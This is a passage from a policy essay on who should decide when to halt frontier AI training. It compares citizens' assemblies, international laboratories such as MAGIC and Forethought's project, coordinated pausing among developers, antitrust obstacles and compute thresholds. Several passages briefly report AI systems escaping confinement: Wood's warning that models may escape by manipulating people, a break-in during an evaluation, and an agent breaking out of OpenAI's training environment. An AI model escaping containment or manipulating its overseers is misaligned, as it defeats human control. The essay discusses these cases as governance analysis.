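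National citizens' assemblies have a mixed record. In Ireland, 99 randomly chosen citizens recommended liberalising the abortion law in 2017, and voters approved the change in a referendum the next year. In France, the government weakened or dropped many of the proposals made by a 150-member climate convention, although President Macron had promised to pass them on unfiltered. Ireland's parliament was willing to act on its assembly's advice, but there is no global parliament to act on the advice of a global assembly. Citizens' Track on AI is campaigning to bring citizen deliberation into international AI governance through the UN's Global Dialogue, and has published recommendations for the Dialogue's next meeting in July 2026.

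### Whether representatives can act in time

States negotiate slowly. According to GPPi's *Global AI Regulation at a Time of Transformation* (2026), the Council of Europe's AI convention took about two years to negotiate, long enough for eight consecutive ninety-day training runs. Adding to an existing treaty can also be slow. After the nerve agent attack in Salisbury in March 2018, members of the chemical weapons treaty took until November 2019 to add Novichok agents to its list of controlled chemicals.

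In *How International Lawyers Should Answer AI Leaders' Wakeup Call*, Koh and Walton (2026) call for urgent international legal efforts to regulate AI in response to the companies' warnings. Existing law offers some faster methods. In civil aviation, a council of elected states adopts safety standards by a two-thirds vote, and they take effect unless a majority of all member countries register disapproval, usually within three months. But individual countries can still declare that they will follow different rules, an option that would defeat the purpose of a worldwide halt.

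DemocracyNext's *AI governance* offers a bolder reply, that deliberation may be a way to slow things down just enough for decisions to be legitimate and safe. This is a good answer if developers have to wait for the decision, but if they can keep training in the meantime, deliberation only delays efforts to restrain them.

No procedure can make a government act faster on a rule it does not want. Kornbluh (2026) reports in *Democracy needs a faster way to control AI* that President Trump said in China that the United States opposes "anything to control" AI.

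### Whose votes would count

If every country had one vote, countries without advanced AI companies could easily outvote the rest. The Group of 77, a coalition of developing countries, has more than 130 members, enough to win a two-thirds vote of all UN members on its own. Its governments might vote for strict limits that would barely affect them. They might also trade their votes for access to chips or models, and the result would then depend more on trade bargaining than on how dangerous they thought the AI was.

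Supporters of state control can reply that these countries would also be harmed by any catastrophe and have as much right to vote as the others. The Montreal Protocol's double majority protects a minority without giving each country in it a veto. An AI treaty could similarly require a majority of all members and a separate majority of those with large data centres. The second group would have so few countries, though, that the United States and China would still have great influence in it.

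An assembly chosen by lot would break up the blocs, since its members would not take instructions from governments. If 100 people represented the world in proportion to population, about 18 would be Indian, 17 Chinese and 4 American. The US government would be unlikely to accept a binding ruling from such a body. Making the assembly purely advisory would avoid that problem, but many members would still come from countries where it is dangerous to contradict the government.

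### What non-experts can decide

Few diplomats or randomly chosen citizens can tell whether a test result shows a dangerous ability or a flaw in the test. The essay *What an AI Citizens' Assembly Should and Should Not Decide* recommends against asking assemblies to diagnose technical incidents, because assemblies take too long, their members usually lack the specialised knowledge, and the details of an incident may be dangerous to share.

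The essay finds assemblies much better suited to deciding how much risk a society should accept and to judging afterwards whether officials acted legitimately. Choosing between the Existential Risk Observatory's two example risk levels, 0.002% and 0.01% a year, is a decision about how much risk to accept. An engineer can explain what each number means but has no better claim than a nurse or a farmer to choose between them. The testers would still have a lot of room to interpret whichever number the public chose.

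Assemblies could also set limits on emergency action in advance. An assembly might decide, for instance, that officials may suspend a training run for thirty days if a test suggests the model can do AI research unaided, and that they must then publish their reasons. A conference of states could adopt the same rule and make it binding. On day 40 of the ninety-day run, officials could stop the training immediately under this rule, which representatives would already have debated. The representatives could review the decision later, when they had time to hear from the developer and the testers.

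## The case for a single international laboratory

In the proposals discussed so far, companies build the most advanced models and someone else tries to find out what they can do. Supporters of a single international laboratory would give both jobs to one institution. If only that institution could train the most advanced AI, its scientists would be the first to see a dangerous ability, and they could stop without fearing that a competitor would overtake them. In the ninety-day run described earlier, 61 days passed between the test result and the final ruling, whereas a laboratory that tested its own model could in principle have stopped on day 40.

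Supporters usually call the idea a "CERN for AI", after the particle physics laboratory outside Geneva.

### How CERN makes decisions

CERN's member states govern it through a Council. Each state sends up to two delegates, usually an official and a scientist, and has one vote. The Council appoints the Director-General, who runs the laboratory, and approves the budget and the research programme. Committees of scientists, many of them from outside CERN, advise on which experiments should get machine time. CERN has safety officers for ordinary hazards such as radiation, but it has no standing procedure for determining whether an experiment could endanger the world.

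Before the Large Hadron Collider started up in 2008, some people feared that its collisions would create microscopic black holes that could destroy the Earth. CERN asked five physicists, most of them on its own staff, to assess the risk. They found no danger, partly because cosmic rays have caused similar collisions for billions of years, and a committee of outside scientists endorsed their report. Opponents sued in the United States and Germany and lost.

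The physicists who assessed the collider's safety had a good argument, but CERN chose them itself, and nobody had set a level of risk at which the Council would have to cancel the machine. They also had to assess the risk only once, because the laws of physics would not change while the collider ran. An AI model gains abilities during training, so an AI laboratory would have to repeat the assessment every few weeks.

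CERN is also a poor precedent for speed. Seifert, in *All sounds good except when you look*, traces it to a December 1949 speech by the physicist Louis de Broglie. The twelve founding states then took more than four years to negotiate and ratify its convention. On that schedule, an AI laboratory proposed today would have its legal basis in 2031.

### A monopoly without a judge

Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis (2023), in *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)*, proposed the most complete monopoly, in which MAGIC would be the only institution in the world permitted to develop advanced AI. AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that can do most of the work people do. Hausenloy and colleagues argue that auditing a finished model is too late because a system can improve rapidly during training. They want constant oversight from a central facility that can abort a training run at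 the first signs of danger.

MAGIC would begin with models about as capable as GPT-4 and look for designs it could prove safe. If it succeeded, it would slowly move on to more capable ones. If a system was "not proven safe", it would stop building and wait for new evidence. This puts the burden of proof on the builder, whereas the Conditional AI Safety Treaty does not settle who bears it. An ambiguous test result on day 40 of the ninety-day run would be enough to stop the work.

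But Hausenloy and colleagues do not say who would decide whether a proof is good enough. A companion proposal, *Taking control* (2023), would let work proceed once "world leaders and AI experts" have determined that it would be safe and beneficial. This seems to require both political and scientific approval. If the leaders and experts disagreed, the laboratory's management would have to guess whose judgment prevailed.

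MAGIC's secrecy would make this worse. Its scientists would work in separate compartments on machines cut off from the internet, and they could go to prison for revealing classified information. The consortium would vet its research before sharing it, even with researchers from its own member countries. The secrecy is there for good reason, since a thief could do a lot of damage with what MAGIC produced. But a scientist who saw the alarming result on day 40, and whose managers wanted to carry on, might commit a crime by telling a member government about it.

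Outside the laboratory, MAGIC relies on two compute thresholds. Member states would ban training runs above the higher one (Hausenloy and colleagues suggest 10²⁴ FLOP) and have cloud computing companies block them. Runs between the two would face monitoring, reporting and regular audits by the country where they took place. A company could therefore train a model just below the ban that turned out to be able to do AI research. Its own government would decide what to do about the model, and MAGIC's scientists, who are supposed to see danger first, might never see it.

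Hausenloy and colleagues want MAGIC to lower the threshold as training methods improve. They have good reason to want it lowered, but the laboratory would then decide how much AI development to allow everyone else.

### A commission, a laboratory and a tribunal

Andrea Miotti, one of MAGIC's designers, was also the lead author of *A Narrow Path*, a 2024 plan to prevent human extinction from AI. The first of its three phases would stop anyone from building superintelligence for twenty years, the second would create international institutions to keep those controls from collapsing, and the third would develop powerful AI under human control. The institutions include a commission, a joint laboratory called GUARD and a tribunal.

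This is a clear improvement on MAGIC. A scientist worried about a model at GUARD could turn to a body outside the laboratory, and a government that disputed a decision could take its case to another body. Much depends on how the commission votes. Wood (2024), in *The Narrow Path*, reproduces audience questions from a webinar on the plan, and one question quotes the plan's rules for an executive board like the UN Security Council. Major states would have permanent seats and could veto the board's decisions. A larger council would elect the other members by a two-thirds vote.

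The questioner thought that vetoes would make the system unworkable, and recalled that disputes over the veto had helped defeat the American and Soviet plans for controlling nuclear energy in 1946. Robert Whitfield, who chairs the trustees of the One World Trust, replied that governments could agree much sooner on a treaty that kept vetoes, and could replace it with a stronger one later. His argument resembles the case for MIRI's two-member Council. It has the same weakness if the board has to vote to stop a run at GUARD, because one permanent member that liked the results could use its veto to keep the run going.

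The same veto would favour caution if the laboratory needed the board's approval to continue. If GUARD had to pause every thirty days until the board renewed its permission, any permanent member could stop the ninety-day run on day 60 by withholding its vote. The drafters would have to choose whether the board votes on stopping a run or on continuing it, and this choice matters more than who sits on the board.

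In the plan's first phase, national regulators would license large models and could shut down a training run or a whole project. The plan also bans AI systems that improve other AI systems, so the model on day 40 would probably be illegal however much computation it had used. One reader of *A Narrow Path* doubted that computing providers and AI developers would use an emergency off switch quickly, because doing so would cost them money. The reader suggested giving the switch to the regulator and letting companies sue for damages if the regulator used it needlessly. The person who has to act quickly would then lose little by being cautious. No other joint laboratory design offers developers compensation for a false alarm.

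### A shared plan for slowing down

Brundage's *My recent lecture at Berkeley* (December 2024) describes a laboratory that would grow out of existing companies. A small coalition of firms and countries would first build secure chips and data centres, then work together on safety, then pool resources to develop AI well beyond human ability, and finally share the benefits. Security comes first because theft is easiest to prevent before there is anything worth stealing.

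Capability triggers would come from the second step, in which the companies would merge their separate if-then commitments into one policy. The policy would include milestones such as a new round of tests whenever the computation had grown by an agreed factor. The companies would also try to break one another's models. Of all these designs, this one has the best answer to who would recognise a trigger, because a tester from a rival company knows the techniques and has no reason to protect somebody else's model. The advantage would shrink in the third step, when the rivals began building one system together and all had a stake in it.

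Brundage wants experts, governments and the public to discuss how much risk the project should accept, and gives the example of a one-in-a-million chance of catastrophe for each new level of capability. The Existential Risk Observatory's stricter example, 0.002% a year, is twenty times higher, but the two figures are hard to compare because a laboratory might pass through several levels in a year or spend several years on one.

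If safety research fell behind, the collaboration could slow down and use its computers for other work. Brundage does not say who would order this. Some decisions would need a consensus and others a majority. Brundage mainly worries that voting could stop the project too easily, since a country with a secret AI project of its own might vote for delay to buy time to catch up. Any agreement that lets a rival order a halt carries the same risk. Brundage suggests giving some decisions to people chosen by lot, who would have no project to protect. Like any citizens' assembly, they would need technical advice.

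Brundage would leave less capable AI outside the laboratory. Governments would use intelligence and data on chip sales to watch for secret projects, and in the early years a country that had not joined might be free to build anything. Brundage acknowledges that how long the laboratory could safely pause would depend on how close behind those outsiders were.

### Votes for investors

In *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025), Forethought, a research group that studies how the world might handle very advanced AI, argues that the satellite company Intelsat is a better precedent than CERN. The United States and its allies founded Intelsat in 1964 to run a global communications network. The negotiations took only two years, partly because the founders signed interim agreements and left the hardest questions for later. Votes depended on how much each country used the system,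 which the founders first estimated from telephone traffic. The paper includes no trigger or rule for halting development.

Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) develops the precedent into a design and includes a draft treaty in plain English. Forethought presents the design as a work in progress and expects many details to be wrong. The United States would found the project with Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Germany, Japan and South Korea, and voting power would depend on investment.

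| Matter | Intelsat in 1964 | Forethought's project |
|---|---|---|
| Basis for votes | Use of the system | Investment |
| US share | 60.1%, never below 50.5% | 52% |
| Ordinary decisions | The United States alone has enough votes | The United States alone has enough votes |
| Important decisions | The United States plus 12.5% of votes | Two-thirds of votes, and two-thirds of founding members |
| Deadlock | After 60 days, some decisions need only the United States plus 8.5% | No rule |

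The project's major decisions include when to deploy a model and when to release its weights, but not when to halt training. The draft treaty requires development to follow a "responsible scaling policy", the sort of if-then framework that AI companies already have. Two-thirds of the votes must approve the policy, so the members would set its limits together, but the United States could decide by itself whether a model had reached one. Its allies might argue that a halt counts as enforcing the project's agreements, which is a major decision. The United States could then not impose a halt alone, but it could still block one, because the other members could not assemble two-thirds of the votes without it.

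Control over even the major decisions may be less shared than it looks. Companies can buy up to 23% of the equity, but their shares carry no votes. If they bought the full 23%, the United States would hold 52 of the remaining 77 percentage points, giving it 67.5% of the votes, slightly more than two-thirds. The only remaining check would be the rule that six of the nine founding members must agree, which the draft treaty omits.

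The allies' real power is physical, because half of the project's data centres would be outside the United States and the leaders of every founding member would have access to kill switches for all the data centres. If technically feasible, the project would also encrypt the weights and divide them among the founders, so that using them required the consent of two-thirds of the founders. Forethought intends these measures for a crisis in which the United States tries to seize the project after it has built AGI. The design does not say whether several leaders would have to act together to use the switches. If one is enough, a Dutch prime minister who thought the model on day 40 was too dangerous could also use them, and the project has nine separate vetoes on continuing. Requiring American agreement would make the switches useless against a US seizure.

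One expert committee would, if necessary, decide when the project had achieved AGI, meaning AI that can do essentially all economically useful work more cheaply than people. That finding would not stop anything, but the members would then have to replace the interim treaty with a permanent one within five years.

Member countries would need approval from Forethought's project for outside training runs above 10²⁷ FLOP and would have to accept oversight to check that the resulting models could not do much to automate AI research. The project does not apply this capability trigger to its own models. Its compute threshold is a thousand times higher than MAGIC's. DeepSeek's V3, at 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, would have been illegal under MAGIC but far below the project's threshold.

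The project would hire one or more companies, such as Anthropic, OpenAI or Google DeepMind, to build the model. A contractor's employees would therefore be the first to see the test results on day 40, much as company employees are today. The governments would own the model but would still depend on the company to tell them what it could do.

### Laboratories meant to catch up

Some proposals use CERN's name for a different purpose. The Centre for Future Generations (CFG), a Brussels think tank, wants Europe to pool money and talent to build its own advanced AI. *Building CERN for AI*, CFG's 2025 blueprint, argues that European firms lag behind American ones by 40% to 70% in adopting AI, and that Europe cannot easily oversee an industry located mostly elsewhere. European Commission President Ursula von der Leyen has also proposed a European AI research council that would pool resources as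 CERN does.

Safety is part of the argument. CFG's *CERN for AI*, an earlier report, calls reliable frontier AI an unsolved scientific problem and says that regulation and foreign companies are unlikely to solve it. A well-funded public laboratory might well make progress on it. But none of these aims requires a capability trigger, and a trigger would be hard to reconcile with the aim of catching up with leading companies. A European laboratory could not forbid training in California or Shanghai, so every month it paused would put it further behind. Its managers would have the same reason as any company's to treat an ambiguous result as a pass.

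Belfield proposed an allied version, a partnership between the American government, its allies and AI companies, alongside the inspection agency discussed earlier. An American-led project might become a monopoly even without an international treaty. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) notes that the Defense Production Act lets the president control the distribution of scarce materials and services needed for national defence. A president might direct so much computing power to a government project that nobody else could train a frontier model. Experts disagree about whether this would work without approval from Congress or the courts.

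Such a project would have the monopoly that MAGIC's designers want, and could pause without losing its lead if it was far enough ahead of China, but the monopoly would not oblige it to pause. Forethought's project falls between the two groups. Forethought wants the lead so that members can slow down at dangerous moments, and considers even a few months' pause very valuable. To get that lead, the project would fund training runs perhaps three or ten times larger than would otherwise happen, which Forethought accepts would bring AGI sooner.

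### The exempt laboratory

All of these designs face the objection that a dangerous model is just as dangerous in an international laboratory as in a company's. When a participant asked Wood whether scientists could run risky AI experiments in secure facilities, as they do with pathogens, Wood replied that supposedly secure biological laboratories have a long history of leaks, and that some AI systems may be able to escape any confinement, by manipulating people if necessary. Wood concludes that governments should forbid certain experiments until it is clear they will be safe. The Hugging Face break-in supports this, since it happened during an evaluation.

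A laboratory that judges its own work makes the danger worse, because its scientists will have spent years on the model and its member governments will have paid for it. Where governments that invest more get more votes, as in Forethought's design, those with the most money at stake also have the most say over whether to stop the model.

The designers' main reply is that the worst pressure on AI companies comes from competition, which a monopoly would remove. This is partly persuasive. A company that pauses today may lose its customers within weeks, while MAGIC would lose only time. The instruction to build AI "as safely as possible" would be easier to follow there than in any company. But a monopoly needs a ban that works everywhere, and the laboratory's own success could weaken that ban. Hausenloy and colleagues acknowledge that if the laboratory learned to get the same abilities from smaller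 models and the method leaked, others could use it to make the largest existing models much more capable.

A cap on the laboratory is a stronger safeguard. Under Bilge's treaty, the joint laboratory would have to stop at a fixed amount of computation, whatever its scientists thought of their model. The framework convention that Cass-Beggs and colleagues propose might set a similar limit based on risk. A joint laboratory could build very high-risk AI, but not even the laboratory could build AI that posed an extreme risk to humanity until sufficient safety measures existed. Separate bodies could make political decisions, give scientific advice, monitor compliance and settle disputes. Somebody would still have to decide which risk category a new model belonged in, and it should not be the laboratory.

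Another reply is to let outsiders stop the laboratory by force. *AGI governance through multi-sovereign deterrence*, which builds on MAGIC, would place most of the world's frontier computing power under one international organisation, which could halt dangerous work by cutting off access to its computers and models. If the organisation itself became dangerous, governments could use collective off-switches or, in extreme cases, intervene alone. Like the protective actions in MIRI's draft, this would let every powerful state respond to a bad decision, but a state might also use that power to block a good one.

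*A CERN for AI is a distraction* argues that campaigners should push for an inspection agency instead of a single laboratory. The two ideas are compatible, and Hausenloy and colleagues accept that an auditing body could complement MAGIC. Inspectors would find one laboratory much easier to monitor than a dozen companies, and they would not risk revealing one firm's secrets to another. They would also need the power to suspend a training run already under way, even if the laboratory's director and the governments that paid for it objected.

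## The case for limits agreed among AI developers

An AI company can stop its own training run in an afternoon, whereas stopping an international laboratory from outside would take a treaty and a new inspectorate. The company's staff also see the test results first. Some researchers and company heads therefore want developers to decide for themselves whether a model has reached a capability trigger, under rules that developers agree with one another and that governments might later enforce. It is difficult, however, to get rival companies to stop when only one of them has failed the test.

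### From a failed test to a shared pause

Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett proposed a way to do this in their 2023 paper *Coordinated Pausing*. Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, considers it the most developed proposal for a pause and describes these steps:

1. Testers evaluate the most advanced models for dangerous capabilities.
2. If a model fails, its developer pauses further work on it.
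3. Other developers receive notice of the failure and pause work on similar models.
4. Researchers investigate the dangerous capability and look for ways to contain it.
5. Work resumes once defined safety thresholds are met.

In the ninety-day run described earlier, the developer would stop on day 40 and notify its competitors. A rival training a similar model would also have to stop, even if it had not yet tested it. Under the Existential Risk Observatory's 2025 treaty, the rival could continue until its own model was audited.

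The shared pause gives companies less reason to hide a failure, because a company that reports one loses much less if its competitors stop too. It could also tempt a company that is far behind to report a failure just to halt the leader. Somebody would also have to decide which models count as similar, and a rival asked to stop would probably insist that its model was different.

The scheme comes in several versions, ranging from voluntary pausing to a legal duty, and they put different people in charge.

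| Version | Who triggers the pause | Who would end it | Antitrust risk, according to Felstead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary pausing | Each company, under public pressure | Each company | Little |
| Formal agreement | The companies, under terms they have agreed | Whoever the agreement names | High |
| Shared auditor | The auditor | Probably the auditor, after new tests | Lower, but still real |
| Legal duty | The law, once a model crosses its thresholds | Whoever the law names, probably a regulator | Largely gone |

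In the auditor version, each company signs a separate contract with the same auditor, which runs the evaluations and triggers the pauses. The auditor would depend on fees from the companies it can stop. But a company could not easily switch to a more lenient one, because its rivals would notice.

### OpenAI's evolving limits

The newest proposal is OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, which Sam Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, published on 30 November 2026. They want AI companies to agree on limits to how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that the limits could loosen as safety methods improve and human abilities grow. A developer would have to show that it had sufficient safeguards before passing each capability threshold.

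Altman and Brockman think the first threshold should be set according to whether people can still monitor what models do. They suggest perplexity, a disputed measure of how well a model predicts text, as a shared yardstick. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models* that Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, had proposed it a week earlier.

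The companies would therefore set the limits, although Altman and Brockman also say that society must decide how far superintelligence should exceed human intelligence. Constantin points out that they do not say where the first limit should be, who would check that companies respected it, or what would happen to a company that exceeded it.

The default rule is cautious, since a developer that reaches a threshold has to wait until it has shown that its safeguards are good enough. If the model in the ninety-day run crossed a threshold on day 40, whoever judged that evidence would in effect decide whether the run continued. If the developer's own board judged it, the arrangement would differ little from the voluntary frameworks of 2023. A panel of competitors might reject a good case to keep a rival waiting.

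*People must remain in control of the future* (Downes, 2026), a short commentary on the proposal, calls it a fancy way of saying that there are no limits. The criticism is right as long as nobody has the power to reject a developer's proof of its safeguards. If someone had that power, the criticism would go too far, because the limit would rise only with an accepted proof and would hold back any developer that couldn't provide one.

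Elsewhere, OpenAI has described a larger role for governments. In September, *Building standards for the next phase of AI* called for a US-led mechanism to align national and international standards. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reported in July that Altman wanted an American-led international forum to certify countries, companies and safety standards. Countries and companies that failed to comply could lose access to markets and to the most advanced models. Such a forum could check the limits that companies had agreed, which would fill the largest gap in the November proposal.

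Altman and Brockman write that "every frontier lab" should be willing to commit to never building superintelligence in a way that surrenders human control. That would include China's leading developers, but they would have to choose to join, and the Chinese government would be unlikely to let a US-led forum certify them.

### Amodei's plan for pacing

Dario Amodei proposed in a September essay that companies play a large part in setting the limits and that outside evaluators check them. The evaluators would come from organisations such as the testing group METR. They would examine the training process as well as finished models, and report incidents. Companies would take enough time to make their models safe, and the evaluators would confirm that they had. That confirmation is the closest thing in the plan to a finding. Amodei wrote in November that Anthropic had begun working with embedded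 evaluators.

The November essay moves from company agreements towards law. It outlines legislation based on five principles:

- requirements for companies to assess risks
- testing and auditing
- embedded evaluators
- speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds its own successors
- pacing the frontier of AI

The speed limits matter most for the model in the ninety-day run, which can do AI research by itself. If the principles became law, legislators would make the final decision on the limits, and the companies would mainly contribute their knowledge of what the models can do.

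In July, according to Axios, Amodei wanted a federal agency, modelled on the Federal Aviation Administration, with immediate power to block a model's release. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, preferred a standards body funded by the industry and overseen by the federal government. It would start with voluntary reviews before release, which could later become a condition of selling in the American market.

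Hassabis's model is FINRA, the organisation through which American brokerage firms police one another. It is the best existing example of an industry making findings about its own members with government backing. FINRA can fine or expel a firm, which can appeal to the Securities and Exchange Commission and then to a federal court. An AI version would therefore specify who can overrule a finding, which many of the treaty proposals do not. But a review before release, once the model has been trained, would come too late to stop a dangerous training run.

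The company agreement in Amodei's plan does not include China's developers. The American government would deal with China separately, seeking cooperation on safety while keeping its export controls. Amodei welcomed the White House's steps to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents.

### What the companies can offer

Developers know their models better than any government does, and they can test one another's, as OpenAI and Anthropic did in a 2025 pilot. Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, argues that joint testing would catch dangers that a single company tends to miss, and that companies relying on one another's safety work have a stake in keeping standards high.

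Companies can also act much faster than diplomats. According to Felstead, METR has found that the length of the software tasks AI can complete alone doubles roughly every four months. At that rate, task length would grow 64-fold in two years, which is about how long governments took to negotiate the Council of Europe's AI convention.

Two companies have recently shown that they can pause work on their models. Constantin reports that, by OpenAI's own account, the company suspended work on its strongest models in September when an AI agent broke out of its closed training environment. Anthropic delayed the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, mainly to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights. In *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, StanislavKrym (2026) quotes Amodei's explanation that no incident prompted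 the delay. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

Both companies stopped without a treaty, a vote or a foreign inspector. But each chose when to stop and for how long, so the two cases are weak evidence that a company would stop because a rival's model had failed a test. In an open letter in 2023, the Future of Life Institute asked every laboratory to pause its largest training runs for six months. The letter attracted tens of thousands of signatures, but no laboratory paused. Felstead thinks this was because none of them could be confident that the others would follow.

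An agreement among developers would at least involve few parties. In September 2026, six AI companies signed a voluntary accord with President Trump that covers internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* adds that the White House was considering making the accord binding. An agreement on capability triggers could follow the same route, starting as a promise and becoming law once the companies had tried it.

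### Conflicts of interest

Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms of that accord as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Many critics doubt that companies with so much money at stake can police themselves. Karpf notes that Anthropic was winning the AI race when Amodei called for it to slow down. Anthropic was also preparing to sell shares to the public and telling investors about a possible market of $30 trillion.

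A company in that position might benefit from rules that hold everyone else back. The Washington Examiner's *Anthropic Armageddon* compares Amodei's proposals to letting the makers of new drugs design the approval process for cheap generics and make it so expensive that none reach the market. The article raises particular concern about restrictions on open-source models.

Amodei replies that competition can also improve safety. Anthropic asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's safety practices attracted them, and Amodei says those companies then become much more interested in those practices. This may well spread good habits that are easy to adopt, but it is less likely to persuade a company to abandon a nearly finished model. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, complains that Amodei asserts, but does not really argue,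 that AI will turn out well if everyone does their job.

Rivalry among developers is a better safeguard for some of the five decisions than for others. It helps with measuring, as in Brundage's plan for a joint laboratory where companies would try to break one another's models. But when companies set the limit, their interests coincide, because all of them would like a limit high enough for their own next model and safety requirements that a newcomer would struggle to afford. There is therefore a reasonable case for letting developers help make the finding, but a much weaker one for letting them decide how much danger is too much.

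### Commitments that companies can revise

A company can change a rule it sets for itself. Anthropic committed in 2023 to pausing if its safeguards lagged behind its models, but in February 2026 it dropped its unilateral commitments to pause. A few months later, in an essay quoted by Felstead, its research institute wrote that Anthropic expected to slow down or pause if other developers at or near the frontier verifiably did the same.

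Anthropic argues that a company that pauses alone only changes who is in the lead, and may let the least careful developers catch up. This is a serious argument, and it also supports coordinated pausing. A promise that depends on what rivals do should be easier to keep, because the company gives up less by keeping it. But until somebody can verify that the others have stopped, the condition isn't met and Anthropic doesn't have to pause.

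Other promises depend on the company's own judgement. Amodei writes that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that AI could not be built safely. OpenAI's charter, which Felstead quotes, commits the company to stop competing with and start helping a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that comes close to building AGI first. Nobody outside OpenAI can establish that a rival project meets that description.

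Anthropic's institute has said that a credible pause must specify "what triggers it, what lifts it, and who adjudicates". A contract could specify all three. Each company might, for example, deposit a large sum with the shared auditor and lose the money if it resumed work without permission. Such a contract would be much harder to abandon than a policy on a website, but the companies could also end up in court over it.

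### Antitrust law

The Sherman Act, the main American antitrust law, prohibits agreements that restrain trade. Courts usually weigh an agreement's benefits against its harms, but they condemn some kinds of agreement outright, including those between competitors to limit what they produce. A coordinated pause looks like one of these, because the companies would be agreeing not to develop or release products.

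The commitments, notices, verification and penalties for defectors that would make a pause work would also get the companies into legal trouble because, as Felstead explains, they all help to prove that an agreement exists. Separate contracts with a shared auditor are easier to defend, but one company's failed test would still reduce what another company could sell.

Courts might not accept safety as a defense to an antitrust claim. An association of American engineers once banned its members from competing on price for contracts, arguing that such competition would endanger the public. The Supreme Court rejected this argument as contrary to the basic policy of the Sherman Act. A court might treat AI companies more leniently, since an AI catastrophe would mostly harm people who had never bought their products. But the companies would have to risk years of litigation to find out, and a losing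 defendant can owe three times the damage it caused.

Amodei accepts that some useful forms of coordination would need government support. The Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission have opened a joint inquiry into their guidance on cooperation between competitors, and new guidance could explain when courts should weigh the benefits of a pause. Felstead considers legislation the cleanest solution, because a company that stops when required by law is not conspiring with anyone, but he also considers it the least likely in the near term. He opposes any general exemption for AI companies.

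The law therefore favours the weakest version of coordinated pausing, in which each company decides for itself. The stronger versions need the government's help, and the government would then have a good claim to set the limit too.

### Developers outside the agreement

American legislation would not apply to training runs in China. In September, Amodei hoped that slowing down might gain an extra year or two before models reached critical levels of capability. In November, he estimated that American companies are rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese models. Unless export controls lengthen that lead, Chinese developers would catch up before American companies had used all of that extra time.

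In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) of the AI Futures Project writes that he thinks even two years would be too short. He expects that making the risk very small would take many years of slower development, which would probably require an international deal that includes China. He would pause AI research as soon as possible to show China that the United States was serious, and resume it only if negotiations failed. Amodei rejects a pause as infeasible and undesirable, partly because he does not want authoritarian states to build advanced AI first.

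The Toda Peace Institute made a related objection to Amodei's earlier proposal of June 2026. It argued that if the risks are as large as he describes, governance cannot be limited to a coalition of democracies. It wants the UN General Assembly to start work on verification, and the countries most exposed to biological and cyber attacks to have a central role in setting testing standards.

Anthropic's institute reached a similar view, that a pause would require several well-resourced laboratories in several countries to stop under the same conditions and check that the others had stopped. Private companies could in principle sign such an agreement without a treaty. But a Chinese developer and its American competitors would all have to give a shared auditor access to their best models. Both governments treat those models as strategic assets, and either could forbid its companies to take part.

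## Whether a trigger can be measured without judgement

Governments would have much less reason to argue over who tests a model if every competent tester got the same result. Inspectors from any country can weigh 8 kilograms of plutonium and agree on the figure. If AI had a measure like that, a treaty could give the job to an American institute, a UN panel or an auditor hired by the companies, whichever was cheapest. If the tests need interpretation, whether a training run stops can depend on who judges the results.

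### Why the drafts count operations

Computation comes closest to a trigger that can be measured without judgement, which is why most drafts regulate it. MIRI's researchers would rather limit capability, but even they settled for computation because nobody can predict a model's abilities before training. Waiting until after training to assess those abilities is risky because, as Scher and colleagues point out, once a dangerous model exists, governments have to control everyone who runs it as well as everyone who might train another.

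The other candidate triggers are harder to measure. Scholefield and colleagues report that Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler considered limits based on a model's design or its training data, and found that design is hard to quantify and that there is no standard way to measure training data.

Arms control has also used numerical limits. Scher and colleagues cite the 1974 Threshold Test Ban Treaty, which capped American and Soviet underground nuclear tests at 150 kilotons, and argue that such caps prevent disputes over the meaning of words. But the cap still left room for dispute over measurement. In the 1980s the Reagan administration said the Soviet Union had probably exceeded it. Many seismologists thought the American formulas overestimated Soviet explosions, because the rock under the Soviet test site carried shock waves better than the rock in Nevada. The treaty took effect only in 1990,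 after each side had let the other's scientists measure an explosion at its test site.

Counting FLOP should be easier than that if inspectors are on site, but they would still need rules for what to count. MIRI's draft counts operations either in a standard 16-bit format or in the format the developer used, whichever gives the higher total. It includes both the main training phase and later training. It does not expressly include the computation an existing model uses to write training data for a new one, so someone would have to decide whether that counts.

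A bigger weakness is that some of the best models need less computation than regulators expected. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, disclosed in December that most Claude models released in 2026 each took less than 10²⁶ FLOP to train, and many took far less. They include models that advanced the frontier, according to the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026). President Biden's 2023 executive order required developers to report training runs above 10²⁶ FLOP, and a Californian bill that the governor vetoed in 2024 used the same threshold. Belfield's proposal has national regulators assess runs above roughly that level, and Forethought's limit for outsiders is ten times higher. A regulator using any of these thresholds would have missed some of the year's most capable models. A limit of 10²⁴ FLOP is much less likely to miss them, but it covers many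 more ordinary models.

### How quickly a limit goes stale

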